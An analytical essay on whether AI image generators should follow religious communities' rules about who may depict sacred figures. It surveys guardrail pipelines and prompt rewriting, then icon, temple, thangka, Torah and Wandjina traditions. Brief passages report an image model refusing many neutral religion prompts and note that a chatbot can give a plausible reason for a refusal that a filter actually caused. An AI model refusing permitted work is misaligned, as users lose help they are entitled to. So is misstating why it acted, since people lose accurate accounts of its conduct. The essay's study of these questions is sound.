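# Should AI systems defer to religious communities' own rules about who may depict the sacred?

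## The question and the kinds of rule at stake

Many religious traditions regulate pictures of what they hold sacred. A tradition may forbid pictures of a god or prophet, allow only certain people to make them, prescribe how those people must work, or restrict how believers use the pictures. Anyone can now make such a picture with an image generator, an AI system that produces pictures or video from a written request. The companies that run these systems have to decide how to treat requests for sacred depictions, meaning images of a being, person or ceremony that a religious community holds holy. Some religious authorities, including Sikh bodies, have told the companies to stop producing them.

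In February 2026 the US journalist Laura Loomer asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, for a picture of the Prophet Muhammad. According to Al Bawaba's *Laura Loomer asks Grok to generate AI image of Prophet Muhammad* (2026), Grok refused on the grounds that most Muslims find such pictures blasphemous and deeply offensive, and that there is a near-universal Islamic consensus against anyone creating them, whatever the style or intention. Loomer objected that she lived in the United States, not a Muslim country, and asked why Grok should worry about offending Muslims there.

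When Grok's image tool appeared in 2024, The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content* described pictures it had produced, including one of Muhammad holding a bomb. This was close to free generation, in which a system produces sacred images on request, subject only to the limits that apply to all images. The 2026 reply has the form of a blanket refusal, in which the system declines every request for a given sacred subject, regardless of who asks or why.

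An AI system defers to a religious community when it follows a rule because it is the community's own, without first judging it correct. This often leads the system to refuse a request, but where a tradition allows a figure to be depicted in one form and not another, the system draws the allowed form.

Each answer to Loomer has some support. A user who is not a Muslim has never agreed to follow Islamic law. Still, a great many people would find the picture hurtful, and the user loses little if the system refuses. A software company with no expertise in theology might also reasonably leave the matter to people who have it.

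### Four kinds of rule

A subject rule limits what anyone may show. For example, *Images of the Prophet Muhammad*, on the art history site Smarthistory, explains that Muslim artists make no images of God because Muslims understand God as having no bodily form. Muslims have disagreed about pictures of the Prophet. Devout Muslims painted him in a world history copied in Iran around 1306–14, and a Turkish biography of 1595–96 contains more than 800 paintings of him. Yet many Muslims, past and present, find any depiction offensive, even one that a Muslim made out of respect. The consensus that Grok cited exists in many communities but has never extended to all of them.

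A maker rule limits who may make a sacred image, by training, office, descent, purity or intention. The Wandjina are spirit beings whose images Aboriginal elders maintain on rock walls in the Kimberley region of Australia. *Wandjina Spirit Images* (2015) records that, under the elders' laws, only descendants of the Wandjina may paint them, unless the painter has express authorisation. In an interview in Japingka Aboriginal Art's *Mowanjum Aboriginal Art*, an artist named Leah says the permitted peoples are the Ngarinyin, the Worrorra and the Wunumbal. Artists with the right descent also paint the Wandjina on bark, shells and canvas, under protocols that the elders oversee, so the subject itself is not forbidden.

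A method rule governs how the maker produces an image, including its proportions, colours or materials, or the prayers that accompany the work. A Hindu applies such a rule in holding that a picture of the god Rama must give him the dark complexion described in the *Ramayana*. A use rule governs what people may do with an image once it exists. For example, Smarthistory notes that no figures appear in mosques or in copies of the Qur'an, and that in some other traditions only certain believers may see an icon, and only at certain ceremonies.

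One request can satisfy three of these rules and break the fourth. Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, interviewed 15 Bangladeshi Hindus about their encounters with AI. One of them, a man of 29, welcomed AI pictures of a devotee's chosen deity because, he said, meditation calls for a clear mental image and not everybody can paint. But an AI picture of Rama with very white skin disturbed him. He objected only to the form, not to the subject, to an ordinary devotee making the picture or to its use in worship. His objection has the same structure as a rule in a codified canon, though it rests on one devotee's reading of scripture.

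The Wandjina case is the reverse. Suppose an illustrator from Sydney with no Aboriginal ancestry asks for a Wandjina, faithful to the rock paintings, for a respectful schoolbook. The subject is permitted and the form is correct, but the illustrator has still broken the elders' law. A veiled Muhammad framed in flames, a style that became common in the sixteenth century, would follow the conventions of one Muslim painting tradition, but displaying it on the wall of a mosque would break a rule about use that the painters of that tradition also followed.

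A subject rule forbids the picture to everyone, so nobody has to work out what sort of maker an image generator is. A maker rule can't be applied until somebody decides whether the machine is inside or outside the permitted group, and there is more than one way to decide. If the generator is a tool, like a brush, the maker is the person who typed the request, so a Worrorra artist who uses it stays within the rule and a tourist does not. If the system itself is the maker, it has no ancestors, so it is outside the group whoever types the request, at least until the elders authorise it.

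Some users already take advantage of this uncertainty. Another man in the study by Das and colleagues is outside the priestly Brahmin caste, and caste norms bar him from touching certain scriptures. He asks an AI system what the books contain and calls this a loophole, since he never handles them. His case concerns texts, but someone barred from painting by a maker rule could reason the same way about a picture.

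Robin M. Jensen, a theologian and art historian, told the design magazine Creative Bloq that whether a work is sacrilegious depends on its effect on the viewer's spiritual experience, regardless of whether a human or an AI produced it. On that view, maker rules and method rules matter little in themselves. Leah's account fits this view only in part. She says that outsiders' paintings have hurt her people, which is an effect on viewers. But her reason for the rule is that the three peoples received the Wandjina to look after a particular country, and that the image belongs there.

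### From request to picture

An AI system usually turns a user's request into a picture in four steps. A language model reads the request and often rewrites it. A filter checks the wording. The image model produces a picture, and another filter checks it before the user sees it. The order varies, and one language model may do both the reading and the first check. The filters and instructions that decide whether a request or a finished image is allowed are called guardrails. Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) observe in *GuardPaint* that most guardrails operate at the start or end of this process and leave the image model itself unguarded.

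The rewriting step is the least familiar. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the language model automatically revises a prompt before generating an image. In the guide's example, the model rewrites a request for a cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf so that the otter wears the scarf, both animals are "cute and friendly", and the image has a heartwarming style that the user never mentioned. Google has a similar tool, which is on by default for several versions of its Imagen model, according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*. Developers can switch Google's tool off, but people who use a finished product usually have no such control.

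These additions carry cultural bias. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) put 8,960 prompts about everyday situations through three systems from OpenAI and Google and collected the rewritten versions. Prompts set in Saudi Arabia gained words such as "desert", "thobe" (a long robe) and "islamic", whatever their topic. The researchers then gave the original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that don't rewrite prompts. The rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped pictures, with marigolds and the Taj Mahal appearing for India. This last test covered mainly English prompts for four countries, so the evidence that rewriting causes the stereotyping is strongest there. Still, the study shows that free generation in a commercial product rarely means sending the user's own words to the image model, so a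 request for a picture of a holy figure may already include someone else's idea of what that figure looks like.

A religious rule could enter at any of the steps, but the check on wording is the simplest place. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes language-model checks that refuse a request before it reaches the image model, followed by a separate monitor that examines the text, any uploaded pictures and the finished image. A subject rule could easily be added to the wording check as one more line in the policy. It would fit an existing catch-all category in OpenAI's safety tests, which covers religious figures, religious satire, fabricated depictions of real people and attempts to trick the system.

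Method rules fit more naturally in the rewriting. An instruction to give Rama a dark complexion, or to veil the Prophet's face, would change the picture without refusing any user. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar research system. One of its checks compares a prompt with a list of sensitive places and a list of inappropriate acts, and flags it only if it resembles entries on both, as with pole dancing in a parliament. A language model then rewrites the prompt, and a checker inspects the resulting image. An operator who wanted to guard against irreverence could add temples to the list of places.

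A filter that checks the finished picture can also apply a rule written in ordinary prose. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, applied five written policies to the same 62 pairs of images, and the share that counted as unsafe ranged from none under the most permissive to 59% under the strictest. The strictest policy rejects any kiss but accepts art in which a couple's modest embrace signifies a holy bond. The researchers had to train a model specifically to follow whichever policy it received, because they found that existing filters, which had learned from a single policy, did far worse when given another.

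Maker rules and use rules are hard to apply at every step, because the filters process only words and pictures and can't detect whether the person typing is Worrorra, has fasted, or will hang the result in a mosque. A user can mention such things in the request, but the system can't check them. A company that wants to respect a maker rule is therefore likely to refuse everyone, including the people the rule permits to make the image.

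### Deference and other motives for refusing

A believer whose image request is refused cannot tell from the refusal alone whether it came from respect for a tradition or from an overcautious filter, and some systems give no reason. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in image generation, reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 29.9% of prompts about religion, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3% of all requests. Some of the blocked prompts were neutral. The prompts probed stereotypes about groups and did not ask for gods or prophets, so the figures do not measure respect for religious rules.

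A company might refuse to depict a sacred subject for at least three reasons other than deference. It might have considered the reasons for the rule and agree that nobody should make the picture. It might act from courtesy, to avoid offending people. Or it might fear violence. Smarthistory notes that deliberately insulting cartoons of Muhammad have drawn violent responses, and an executive who remembers the deadly 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* could prefer a refusal without having any religious reason.

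A company's motive for refusing matters when circumstances change. A company that refuses out of agreement should stop refusing when it meets a better argument, and one that refuses out of courtesy can relent when no believer will ever see the picture. Fear lasts as long as the threat does. A company that defers should change course only when the community changes its rule or grants permission. Grok's answer to Loomer mixed courtesy with deference by citing both offence and the consensus of Islamic schools. Her retort about living in the United States was aimed at the courtesy. An objection to the deference would be that a community's rule has no authority over people outside it, whether or not anyone takes offence. Grok's answer is weak evidence of xAI's own motive, because a language model can generate a plausible reason for a refusal that a filter actually caused.

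The motive also affects which communities a company protects. A company acting out of fear will favour traditions with violent defenders and do nothing for the Wandjina's custodians. In 2010 the artists' corporation at Mowanjum complained to the Arts Law Centre of Australia about a sculpture and an exhibition of paintings. The centre could not identify an obvious remedy, according to *Safeguarding Cultural Heritage* (2011), published by the World Intellectual Property Organization. The artists have since obtained a trademark, but in 2010 the law did not compel outsiders to refrain from painting a Wandjina. Deference matters in such cases because obedience to the state does not protect the community's rule.

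### Who would owe it

The duty to defer, if there is one, could fall on the user, the company or the system. A non-Muslim who doesn't ask for a picture of the Prophet because Muslims forbid it is deferring, like a visitor who takes off their shoes at a temple door. A Muslim who never asks for one is following Muslim law as he or she understands it, which is not deference in the sense used here. If only users have this duty, a company may let its system generate such pictures and leave the decision to each user's conscience.

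A company is in a different position because a single decision about a filter applies to everyone who uses the product, including outsiders who reject the rule and believers who interpret their own tradition differently.

An image company has to choose how much judgement to hand over to its software, but it does not have to settle whether software can owe anything to anyone. OpenAI trains its monitor to reason about a prompt's purpose as well as the written policy, so the model already makes part of the decision case by case, with no employee watching. A company could give such a model a fixed list of forbidden subjects. It could also train the model to find out what a community's rule is and give it weight. The system itself would then be deferring, though the company would still be responsible for the result. Either design could fail a Worrorra artist who asks for a Wandjina. The elders'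 law entitles the artist to the image, so a system that refuses because it cannot confirm the artist's descent overrides one of the people whose rule it was meant to respect.

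## How traditions decide who may make a sacred image

Ancestry determines who may paint a Wandjina, but most traditions have other criteria for makers. Russian bishops cared whether an icon painter drank, and rabbis cared what a scribe had in mind as he wrote God's name. A community with such a rule also needs someone to enforce it and must decide what to do with an object the wrong person has already made.

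### Icon painters and bishops

In 754 Emperor Constantine V called bishops who opposed images to the palace of Hieria, near Constantinople. They condemned pictures of Christ and blamed the painter, who out of "sinful love of gain" tried with "polluted hands" to show what people should only believe in their hearts. The Second Council of Nicaea overturned their ruling in 787, after hearing it read aloud and answered passage by passage. The Way of Beauty's *The Artist and the Church* gives the reply to the charge against painters in an 1850 English translation. The council heard that the practice of making images came from the Church's own tradition, not from painters, and that "the workmanship alone is the painter's".

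The rest belonged to the Fathers, the revered early teachers who had built the churches. Modern writers often quote a freer version, in which the Fathers select and arrange the subject, and present it as the council's instruction to artists. Lawrence Klimecki, the Catholic deacon who wrote the article, notes that the sentence is not in the council's canons and reads it as a statement of how people saw the matter in the eighth century. The Greek word for the Fathers' share, *diataxis*, can mean an arrangement or an ordinance. The council may have meant that the Church fixes the composition of each picture, or only that the Church, not the painter, decided to have pictures at all. The second meaning answers Hieria's charge more directly, but later Orthodox practice followed the first.

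Nicaea placed few other limits on the maker. Hart, in *The Theology of the Icon*, quotes its definition, which allows icons in paint, mosaic "or any other material that is fit", on church walls and vestments, in houses and in streets. Tradition supplied the standard instead. In *Duodecimum Saeculum* (1987), a letter for the council's 1,200th anniversary, John Paul II stressed that the bishops had affirmed both written and unwritten Church tradition as the norm for faith and discipline. Hart explains that likeness matters because an icon relates to a particular saint by resembling that person, although wood and pigment share nothing of the saint's nature. A believer who kisses the panel is addressing the saint, so if a painter made up a new face for Saint Peter, it would be unclear whom the believer was addressing.

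Russian bishops made these expectations a rule for icon painters. Tsar Ivan IV called a council in Moscow in early 1551, and Wilkiel (2020), in *Postanowienia Soboru Stu Rozdziałów z zakresu teologii praktycznej*, traces its name, the Stoglav, to the hundred chapters of its final document. Chapter 43 says that a painter must be humble, gentle and devout, and must avoid idle talk, quarrels, envy, drink and theft. He should fast, pray and see his confessor often, and marry if he cannot remain celibate. He must copy the established patterns carefully and never depict God from his own imagination.

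The council put bishops in charge of icon painting. Each bishop was to find the best painters in his diocese and have them supervise the others. Masters had to train pupils and present them to the bishop, who decided whether they could go on to paint. If a master passed off someone else's icon as the work of an incapable pupil, the bishop was to punish the master and bar the pupil from painting. Untrained men who had been selling crude icons to villagers had to stop and learn from a good master. Those who could not learn had to find other work, even if they pleaded that icons were their living, since God had given people many other crafts. These penalties fall on the painter, and the chapter does not make an icon's holiness depend on whether its painter was sober.

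*To whom then will ye liken God?*, a study of Russian images of God, reports that the council named Andrei Rublev's icon of the Trinity, together with Greek icons, as the correct pattern for that subject. This supervision did not end disputes over what the tradition was. When the state official Ivan Viskovaty objected in 1553 to new icons showing God the Father, a council of bishops defended them by citing older examples in Russia and Greece. Another Moscow council forbade such images in 1666–67, but painters in the village of Palekh kept producing them. The same study attributes this largely to their faithful copying of sixteenth- and seventeenth-century models, which followed the rule on method even though the images broke the rule on subject.

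The Roman Catholic Church instead regulated the images themselves. In 1563 the Council of Trent decreed that nobody could put up an unusual image in a church or anywhere else without the bishop's approval. It also forbade images that suggested false doctrine or had a seductive beauty. The decree set no conditions for the painter's training, sobriety or prayers. Inquisitors in Venice also focused on the image in 1573, when they questioned Paolo Veronese about the buffoons, dwarfs and German soldiers in his *Last Supper*. They ordered him to correct the canvas within three months. Veronese renamed it *The Feast in the House of Levi*, after a different biblical meal, and continued to work as a painter.

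### Hindu temple sculptors

In South India the maker of a temple image is traditionally a *sthapati*, a master who may also design the temple. Many sthapatis belong to the Vishvakarma communities, whose members trace their descent to the craftsman of the gods, and fathers teach the work to their sons. The *Mayamata*, a medieval treatise from the region, requires a sthapati to know the sciences, including mathematics, to have a sound body, and to be just, compassionate and free from envy. The assistant who handles the measuring cord may be his son or his pupil, which leaves some room for people from outside the family. Since 1957 a state college at Mamallapuram, near Chennai, has also taught the craft.

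A sculptor works partly from a *dhyana shloka*, a meditation verse that describes the deity as a worshipper should picture it. One that Hindus often recite to Ganesha describes a moon-coloured figure in white clothes, with four arms and a kind face. It leaves out the elephant's head and what the four hands hold. Someone who knew only the verse could not carve a recognisable Ganesha, so the sculptor also depends on a teacher or a fuller description.

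The other texts fix the proportions, a subject known as iconometry. In the *Brihat Samhita*, the sixth-century astronomer Varahamihira bases the image's size on the height of the temple door. The sculptor subtracts an eighth of that height and divides the rest into three equal parts, one for the pedestal and two for the image. A door 240 centimetres high gives a pedestal of 70 centimetres and an image of 140. The sculptor then divides the image's height into finger-widths, called *angulas*, with 120 for Rama and 108, 96 or 84 for other figures. The face of a Rama 140 centimetres tall, at 12 angulas, is 14 centimetres long.

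Varahamihira also records that an earlier authority, Nagnajit, made the face 14 angulas long, a measure Varahamihira calls Dravidian, or southern. Bronze casters at Swamimalai in Tamil Nadu work out the proportions with a strip of coconut leaf, which they cut to the height of the image and fold to mark off its parts.

Some writers also wanted image-makers to have the right state of mind. According to the *Shukranitisara*, a treatise on government, they should be practised in contemplation, which is a better guide to the deity's form than even direct observation. Scholars dispute the work's age, and some date it to the nineteenth century, so it is weak evidence of what early sculptors did.

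The master answers for his workshop, and the priest who is to install the image can reject it. Varahamihira warns that an image with excessive limbs brings danger from the king, one with deficient limbs brings illness to its maker, and one with a sunken belly brings famine. He attributes these misfortunes to faulty form, so an outsider who got the measurements right would avoid them. Hereditary sculptors hold their position because people trust them to get the measurements right, and a temple might still refuse to hire an outsider who could do the same.

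### Tibetan scroll painters

A painter of *thangkas*, the scroll paintings of Tibetan Buddhism, begins by drawing a vertical line down the middle of the cloth and builds a measuring grid around it, which the paint later covers. The unit is again the figure's own finger-width, called a *sor* in Tibetan. In the system of the *Kalachakra Tantra*, an Indian scripture of about the eleventh century, a standing Buddha is 125 sor tall, ten times the length of his face.

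Suppose a painter wants a standing Buddha 50 centimetres high. If the height is divided into 125 sor, one sor is 4 millimetres. The face is 5 centimetres long, and so are the distances from the throat to the heart, from the heart to the navel, and from the navel to the base of the trunk. The outstretched arms would span 50 centimetres, because Buddhist scriptures list an arm span equal to the height among the bodily marks of a Buddha. Another scripture, the *Samvarodaya Tantra*, makes the total 120 sor, and Tibetan scholars argued over which count was correct. The face is a tenth of the height on either count, but a part four sor long grows from 16 millimetres to nearly 17 when the total is 120. Wrathful deities have fewer face-lengths to the body, which makes them look squat and powerful.

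A painter qualifies through apprenticeship, drawing heads and then whole figures on the grid until the teacher is satisfied. Monks and laymen both paint. Sons often follow their fathers, but no general rule reserves the work for certain families. Ritual preparation matters most for tantric deities, whose practices teachers share only with initiates, and a painter of such a deity should have received the initiation. The *Manjushrimulakalpa*, an Indian ritual manual that Tibetans translated in the eleventh century, has an especially strict procedure that commercial workshops seldom follow. A young girl spins the thread for the cloth, and the painter bathes, dresses in clean clothes and takes the vows of a fast day before starting.

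The lama who consecrates a finished painting can also examine it. Painters are taught that a figure with the wrong proportions is an unfit support for the deity. The lama can find that fault by measuring the figure, but he can't tell from the painting whether the painter was initiated, so he has to know the painter or take his word.

### Jewish scribes and a robot

Jewish law restricts religious images, but its rules about who may write sacred texts are a close parallel. A Torah scroll, a handwritten copy of the five books of Moses, is fit for a congregation to read aloud from only if the right person wrote it in the right way. In the Babylonian Talmud, at Gittin 45b, Rav Hamnuna teaches that a scroll is unfit if its writer was a heretic, an informer, a gentile, a slave, a woman, a minor, a Samaritan or an apostate. He applies the same list to *tefillin*, the boxes of verses worn on the arm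 and head, and to the texts that Jews fix to their doorposts.

His argument rests on two commands in Deuteronomy, to "bind" God's words and to "write" them. Only people who have the duty of binding the words, and who accept it, may write them, however good anyone else's handwriting is. Some non-Orthodox congregations now read from scrolls written by women, while Orthodox ones keep to the list.

The rabbis disagreed about what to do with a scroll disqualified because of who wrote it, even if every letter was correct. Rav Nahman reports a tradition that people should burn a scroll written by a heretic and store away one written by a gentile. Among the other teachings in the same discussion, some require people to burn the gentile's scroll too, and others allow them to read from it.

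The scribe must also write with the intention of making a holy text, and Jewish law has him say so aloud when he begins and again before he writes each name of God. A case at Gittin 54b shows how hard this intention is to check. After selling a scroll, a scribe told Rabbi Ammi that he had written the divine names in it without the proper intention. Rabbi Ammi ruled that the scribe should lose his whole fee, because a scroll with such a defect is worth nothing, but he refused to disqualify the scroll on the scribe's word alone. Examiners can find a missing or malformed letter, now often with software that compares a scan with the correct text. To judge intention, they rely on the scribe's reputation, and many communities use only scribes certified by a rabbinic body.

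In July 2014 visitors to the Jewish Museum Berlin could watch an industrial robot write a Torah scroll. The artists' group robotlab had programmed it for Hebrew script and fitted it with a calligraphic nib. According to Jewish Museum Berlin's *bios [torah]* (2014), the robot was to work ten hours a day at human writing speed and write 304,805 letters on 80 metres of paper in about three months. The museum said a scribe needs a year or more, though Associated Press' *Robot writes Torah at Berlin’s Jewish Museum* gave the time as nearly a year. The museum planned to add the first of two scrolls to its collection.

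The museum said from the start that no synagogue could use the robot's Torah. Scribes write with a quill and special ink on parchment from a kosher animal, and they bring training, blessings and devotion to the work, all of which the robot lacked. Reuven Yaacobov, a rabbi and scribe who demonstrated the traditional method at the museum, said in Biblical Archaeology Society's *The Robo Scribe* that a holy Torah needs a goose feather, parchment and a process "filled with meaning". He also told the BBC that "anything done by a machine is worthless", according to Fox News' *Robot takes on ancient ritual of Torah writing in museum installation*.

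The scroll broke rules about both method and maker, so its rejection does not show how much the use of a machine mattered. A pious, certified scribe who wrote on paper with a steel nib would also have produced an unfit scroll. In a better test, the robot would use parchment, a quill and kosher ink, and a scribe beside it would declare the intention and press the button. Yaacobov's remark suggests that he would reject that scroll too.

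### Painters of the Wandjina

The three peoples who may paint the Wandjina are divided into clans, each with its own country and its own Wandjina. The right to paint comes with belonging to a place as well as to a people. Blundell (1982), in *Symbolic Systems and Cultural Continuity in Northwest Australia*, describes how each clan is linked to its country and its Wandjina. In the Dreamtime, the era of creation, each Wandjina shaped the land and then went into the rock at a particular shelter, leaving its "shadow" there as a painting. The country around the shelter became the clan's estate. Children's souls come from nearby waterholes, where a father finds them in a dream, so the members of a clan are in effect the descendants of its Wandjina.

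Because the Wandjina made the first pictures themselves, a human painter at a rock shelter renews an image rather than composing one. This work is a duty, and O'Connor (2013) cites earlier fieldwork in which communities chose one man, or very few, to paint each site. Sam Woolagoodja, a Worrorra leader, was responsible for repainting hundreds of cave images along the Kimberley coast, and AustLit records that the responsibility passed to his son Donny. The National Native Title Tribunal lists access to painting sites "to freshen or repaint images" among the rights that native title holders keep on certain pastoral leases, so Australian law protects part of this duty.

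Accounts differ on how much a painter needs besides descent. Adrian Newstead, a Sydney gallery owner, says in Creative Spirits' *What are Wandjinas?* that only a few Aboriginal artists gain the right to depict Wandjinas, after years of initiation and ceremony. Leah Umbagai, the Mowanjum artist who described the rule to Japingka Aboriginal Art, also mentions initiation, but she describes the right as belonging to the three peoples generally. The arts centre where she works has about 120 artists, aged from 3 to 90. Newstead's description fits painting in the rock shelters better than painting in the studio, and Umbagai is closer to the people who apply the rule.

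Who belongs by descent is not entirely clear either. Blundell describes clans that pass from father to child. But when members of the three peoples claimed native title in *Neowarra v State of Western Australia* (Federal Court of Australia, 2003), they defined membership by an inherited link to a clan estate through either parent. O'Connor also reports Wandjina paintings on the lands of the Unggumi and the Bunuba, who call the figures Waliarri. An outsider applying the elders' rule would have to ask the elders about such cases.

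The painter must also follow rules of form. A Wandjina has eyes and a nose but no mouth. Custodians explain the ban on mouths in several ways, but the ban itself does not vary. Sam Woolagoodja said that the Wandjina are too powerful to need speech. According to WIPO, their power comes down to earth through the line that looks like a nose, and they are too powerful for anyone to paint them with mouths. In an older account that Blundell cites, the Wandjina once had mouths, which they used to blow rain over the land, but later lost them.

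The choice of materials is more flexible. On rock, painters used ochre, white clay and charcoal, often mixed with saliva. Umbagai says that different ochres belong to different countries and kin groups, but that artists turned to acrylic when they could not travel home to collect ochre. O'Connor, Barham and Woolagoodja (2008), in *Painting and repainting in the west Kimberley*, regard the canvases as a continuation of rock painting by people whom missions and governments had moved off their land.

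Even repainting by Aboriginal people has caused a dispute. In 1987 a Ngarinyin project set out to teach young people their culture, partly by repainting Wandjina sites in the Gibb River region. Somebody complained that this was desecration, and the Western Australian Museum investigated. Mowaljarlai, Vinnicombe and colleagues replied to the controversy with an Aboriginal account of the project in *Repainting of images on rock in Australia* (1988). Archaeologists may value an old layer of paint that custodians have a duty to cover to keep a living spirit strong.

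From 2006, an anonymous graffiti artist from outside the three peoples stencilled a Wandjina across Perth more than 500 times. He told the makers of a short film, described in Australian Screen's *Who Paintin' Dis Wandjina?*, that he had thought Aboriginal people would like to see their images on land that was once theirs. Women from those peoples answered that the Wandjina belongs in the Kimberley and that even an Aboriginal person should not paint his own people's images in another people's country. They also asked where the songs and language were that go with the painting. The artist agreed to seek permission before using the image again. Cultural Survival quotes David Mowaljarlai, a Ngarinyin expert in traditional law also known as Banggal, applying the same principle to himself: "I can't go stealing another man's story!"

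### The Katoomba sculpture

Persuasion failed in Katoomba, a town in the Blue Mountains west of Sydney. In March 2010 the gallery owner Vesna Tenodi put up a stone sculpture of Wandjina figures beside a busy road. A non-Indigenous artist had carved it on commission, and it weighed eight tonnes, according to the Aboriginal Art Directory (2010). The gallery also showed paintings by another non-Indigenous artist, many of which showed the Wandjina with mouths. The custodians lived more than 4,000 kilometres away, but Arts Law's *Wandjina* reports that the Aboriginal people of the Blue Mountains felt embarrassed and responsible because the offence was happening on their land.

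Tenodi did not accept that the elders controlled the image. In a statement that WIPO quotes, she said the Wandjina had given her the right, adding, "I speak for Wandjinas, to the Aboriginal people." The qualification she claimed was direct contact with the spirits, which no outside body could test. The custodians could point to inherited office and to recognition by other Aboriginal groups, who leave depicting the Wandjina to the three peoples.

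The law offered the custodians little help in enforcing the rule itself about who may make the image. Copyright protects particular works by individual artists, but the first painters had died long ago and the sculpture copied no known picture. The artists' corporation then complained to the consumer regulator that the gallery was misleading the public by implying that it had an Aboriginal licence. The regulator could not conclude that Tenodi had claimed to have permission, and said she might not need any. As the controversy spread, it became harder to argue that the public was being misled, since newspaper readers could hardly believe that the custodians approved.

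A planning rule succeeded where these had failed. The sculpture needed the local council's consent because it stood in public view, and the council had to consider its social impact. In October 2010 the council refused consent because it judged that the sculpture offended or distressed Aboriginal and other residents. The Land and Environment Court dismissed the owners' appeal on 21 June 2011, and the sculpture came down that November, according to *Katoomba Kataclysm* (2012).

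Tenodi called the decision an attack on artistic freedom. The Arts Law Centre, which had made submissions against the sculpture, replied in *Wandjina Sculpture* that the case had limited a business's right to display a work in a certain location, not the artist's right to create it. This is a significant concession, because under the elders' law the wrong began when an unauthorised person carved the figures. The court dealt only with their place beside the road, though restricting their display happened to serve the purpose of a rule about who may make them.

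The custodians later found a partial remedy. In October 2011 lawyers applied to register the word "Wandjina" and a stylised head as trade marks. They first had to decide who would own them, because trade mark law has no category for ownership by three peoples with separate land councils. As Arts Law's *Protecting The Wandjina* recounts, they chose the Kimberley Aboriginal Law and Cultural Centre, which represents about 30 language groups, including these three. IP Australia, the government's intellectual property office, registered both marks in December 2014. The centre can use them to stop a tour operator from using the head as a logo, but the lawyers warned that it could not use them to stop someone from naming a racehorse Wandjina.

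### The qualifications compared

The table shows what each tradition requires of the maker. In it, initiation and certification count as forms of office because another person has to confer them.

| Tradition | Skill | Office | Descent | Purity | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian icons under the Stoglav | Training with a good master and faithful copying | Bishop's permission | No requirement | Sobriety, chastity, fasting and confession | Piety, with no set formula |
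| Hindu temple sculpture | Command of proportions and descriptive verses | Standing as a sthapati | Customary, with some room for pupils | Sound body and good character | Contemplation, in some texts |
| Tibetan scroll painting | Command of the measuring grid | Initiation for tantric deities | No general requirement | Bathing and temporary vows for some works | Devotion to the deity |
| Torah scrolls | Correct letters and materials | Certification in many communities | Jewish status, by birth or conversion | Religious observance | Essential, and spoken aloud |
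| Wandjina painting | Correct form, with its songs and stories | Elders' authority, and initiation in some accounts | Essential unless the elders authorise someone else | No separate rule in these accounts | Care for the Wandjina and its country |

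## How an image becomes holy, and what an unconsecrated picture is

In the usual Hindu view, a finished statue of Vishnu is still a piece of stone, even if a qualified sculptor carved it to the correct proportions. It becomes holy only through a rite of consecration. If the god arrives with the rite, the rules about who may carve the statue might exist only to prepare the stone, and might have no bearing on a picture on a phone. The argument is weaker for Orthodox icons, which many Orthodox writers regard as holy without any rite.

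### Breath and sight in a Hindu temple

The Hindu rite is called *prana pratishtha*, the establishment of breath. The Pluralism Project's *Murti* describes how temples in the United States perform it on statues shipped from workshops in India. Priests kindle sacred fires and invoke the god's presence into the fire and into pots of water. Meanwhile, the statue spends one night in water, another in grain and another in flower petals. Lay members may bathe it during this period, the only time anyone but a priest may approach it directly.

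The craftsman then carves the pupils of the eyes. No mortal could bear the god's first gaze, so the priest holds up a mirror to reflect it back. A cow is the first living creature the god sees, followed by young girls. On the final day, with the statue in its sanctum, gold or silver threads carry the god's power to it from the fire altar outside. The priests finish by pouring the water from the pots over the statue, along with milk, honey, yogurt and sandalwood paste. From then on, a priest must serve the god every day, even if no worshippers come. Murty (2022) teaches in *M30 Pratishtha and Jirnoddhara* that the steps are almost the same in temples of Shiva, Vishnu and the goddess Shakti.

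Some medieval manuals also describe the sculptor's part. *Pratistha*, Colas's study of the ritual texts, covers the manuals of the Vaikhanasas, a priestly tradition devoted to Vishnu, in which the image's eyes are opened twice. The craftsman first draws or carves them in silence. A ceremony then purifies the image of his touch, and the priest mimes the craftsman's work while reciting sacred formulas. Colas argues that the rite came to erase the image's human origin, and that priests imposed strict standards on craftsmen so that the images would suit the ritual. The *Mayamata* gives the whole eye-opening to the craftsman and mentions no purification. Colas suspects that priests and craftsmen were competing for control of the ceremony.

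Hindu writers have also disagreed about what the rite changes. Varahamihira's chapter on installing images mentions neither the opening of the eyes nor any transfer of power. The eleventh-century philosopher Udayana denied that the rite gives the image a special power. As Colas summarises him, he held that the deity becomes conscious of itself as present in the image. The Hindu teaching site Sri Deva Sthanam says that the real installation takes place "in the minds and hearts of the participants". On all of these views, a statue still becomes fit for permanent temple worship at the ceremony.

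### The Buddha's eyes

In Sri Lanka a craftsman performs the decisive act, painting the image's eyes. Richard Gombrich's *The Consecration of a Buddhist Image* (1966) describes the village ceremony that Sinhalese Buddhists call *netra pinkama*, roughly "meritorious action of the eyes". The craftsmen first dress up and make offerings to eight spirits called Bahiravas. In an older version of the ceremony the painter dressed as a prince, which may recall a time when the king sometimes painted the eyes.

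DeCaroli's *Avoiding Eye Contact* summarises what Gombrich saw next. The craftsman painted the eyes using a mirror so that he never met the Buddha's gaze directly. Helpers then blindfolded him and led him out of the temple, so that the first thing he saw was a waterpot or other vessel. Symbolically sacrificing the vessel removed the power left in his gaze. The Conversation's *How sacred images in many Asian cultures incorporate divine presence* says a monk does the painting, but Gombrich's notes refer to a craftsman. The article also quotes Gombrich's observation that before the ceremony people give a statue "no more respect than one would give the materials" it is made of.

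The monks Gombrich spoke to regarded the statue as an inert reminder of the Buddha and tolerated the ceremony as a harmless mistake, but the artists and villagers took it very seriously. Gombrich thought the two attitudes could exist in the same person. Every Sinhalese Buddhist knows that the Buddha was a man who died, yet most behave as if he were still present and aware.

Flat pictures can also go through these rites. Gombrich mentions in his notes a sixteenth-century edict about an eye ceremony for a cloth painting of the Buddha. Tibetans usually consecrate their scroll paintings, and according to Himalayan Art Resources' *Consecration & De-consecration*, nobody can later remove the blessing from a painting.

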